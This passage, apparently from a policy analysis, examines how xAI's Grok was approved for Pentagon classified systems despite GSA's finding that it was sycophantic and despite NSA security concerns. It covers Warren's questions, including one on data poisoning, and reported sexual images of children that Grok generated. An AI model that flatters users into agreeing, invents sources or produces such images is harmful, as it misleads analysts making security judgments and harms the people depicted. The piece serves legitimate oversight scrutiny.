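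GSA officially responded that a model's absence from its offering "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". It said the pace of approvals depended on the provider's readiness and on GSA's own "uncompromising evaluation standards". Neither this statement nor the later agreement shows whether Grok had passed or failed a test.

### How Grok reached classified systems

Four days before the Journal's report, a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement for the military to use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The New York Times had reported the signing first. According to Public Citizen's account of the Journal's report, agencies had raised their concerns before the Pentagon approved Grok. The account doesn't show whether the officials who signed the agreement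 had read the reviews.

The Pentagon was looking for alternatives to Anthropic's Claude, which until then had been the only model available in the military's most sensitive systems. Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons to meet the Pentagon's standard of "all lawful purposes". xAI accepted that standard, and administration officials insisted that Google and OpenAI would have to accept it too.

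The publicly stated condition for entry was therefore a contract term, and Axios doesn't mention a test that Grok had to pass. The Pentagon may also have had private technical conditions, but the public account is mostly about which uses each supplier would allow. That fits the approach later set out in NSPM-11, which lets a supplier's conduct count against it regardless of its model's performance.

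xAI's deal with the military doesn't show that any of the intelligence agencies in the Defense Department, such as the NSA and NGA, has approved Grok for analysis. Under ICD 505, each agency would still have to consider the particular use. Axios also reported that it was unclear whether xAI could fully replace Anthropic or how long that would take.

### Warren's questions

Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published her letter, dated 15 March, on 16 March. She made ten requests and asked for answers by 30 March, unclassified as far as practicable. She requested a copy of the agreement, a summary of the concerns that GSA and the NSA had raised, and an explanation of what the Pentagon had done about each one. She also asked what would protect Grok from data poisoning and whether the department had put it through its usual test and evaluation process for purchases.

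Most of Warren's letter concerns leaks, cyberattacks and harmful content. She cites an estimate by researchers that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. These are serious complaints about xAI's safeguards, but they reveal little about whether Grok would misrepresent an intelligence report. She did not ask directly about sycophancy or fabrication, but her request for a summary of GSA's concerns could still bring out the finding about sycophancy if the Pentagon answered fully.

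In February, Public Citizen, with more than 30 other organisations, sent the White House budget office its third letter urging the government to bar Grok from federal agencies.

### Which findings had consequences

As far as is publicly known, neither GSA's finding that Grok was sycophantic nor the NSA's security concerns kept the model out of classified systems. Since the security concerns didn't stop it either, it is harder to conclude that officials ignored GSA's finding because it was about the quality of answers. Neither agency had any evident power to refuse the model on the Pentagon's behalf.

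The public case against DeepSeek included an analytic fault, since the House committee complained of censorship and manipulation. But the case also included accusations of spying and theft, and Congress didn't give the analytic fault as the legal reason for the ban. Officials didn't publicly reject either DeepSeek or Grok for flattering users or inventing sources.

CAISI did not include Grok among the American models in its 2025 evaluation, so that study gives no basis for concluding that Grok was accepted despite doing worse than DeepSeek. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to publish evaluations of Chinese models, whereas the findings on Grok came out through unnamed officials. An American model with a similar fault could therefore look better because nobody had published its score.

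#### Other explanations for Grok's admission

The reviewers may have tested an older version, and xAI could have fixed the faults before the Pentagon signed. Officials would need to repeat the reviewers' tests on the new version before relying on this explanation, because a newer model isn't necessarily less sycophantic.

The Pentagon may also have limited what its staff can use Grok for. The supplier allows "all lawful use", but the department can still set narrower limits. A sycophantic model could be acceptable for translating manuals, where users rarely express an opinion about the answer, but unsuitable for judging whether a foreign government is bluffing. Warren asked whether the department planned to use Grok in critical operational systems and, if so, how it would prevent targeting mistakes.

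Engineers could have added safeguards that the public doesn't know about. They might have restricted Grok to approved documents, which would reduce the risk from poisoned web pages. They might also have had it answer each question before the analyst gave her view. This order should reduce sycophancy in the first answer, but the analyst could still push back until the model's answer matched her view. Evaluators would have to test the whole conversation to find out whether the safeguard worked.

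Officials may have decided that the risk was worth taking. The Pentagon depended on a single supplier and was in a dispute with it, and defense officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. A second model with known faults could be better than no second model if staff knew about the faults and checked for them. That would require the reviewers' findings to reach the people using Grok, including any analyst who asks it for a second opinion.
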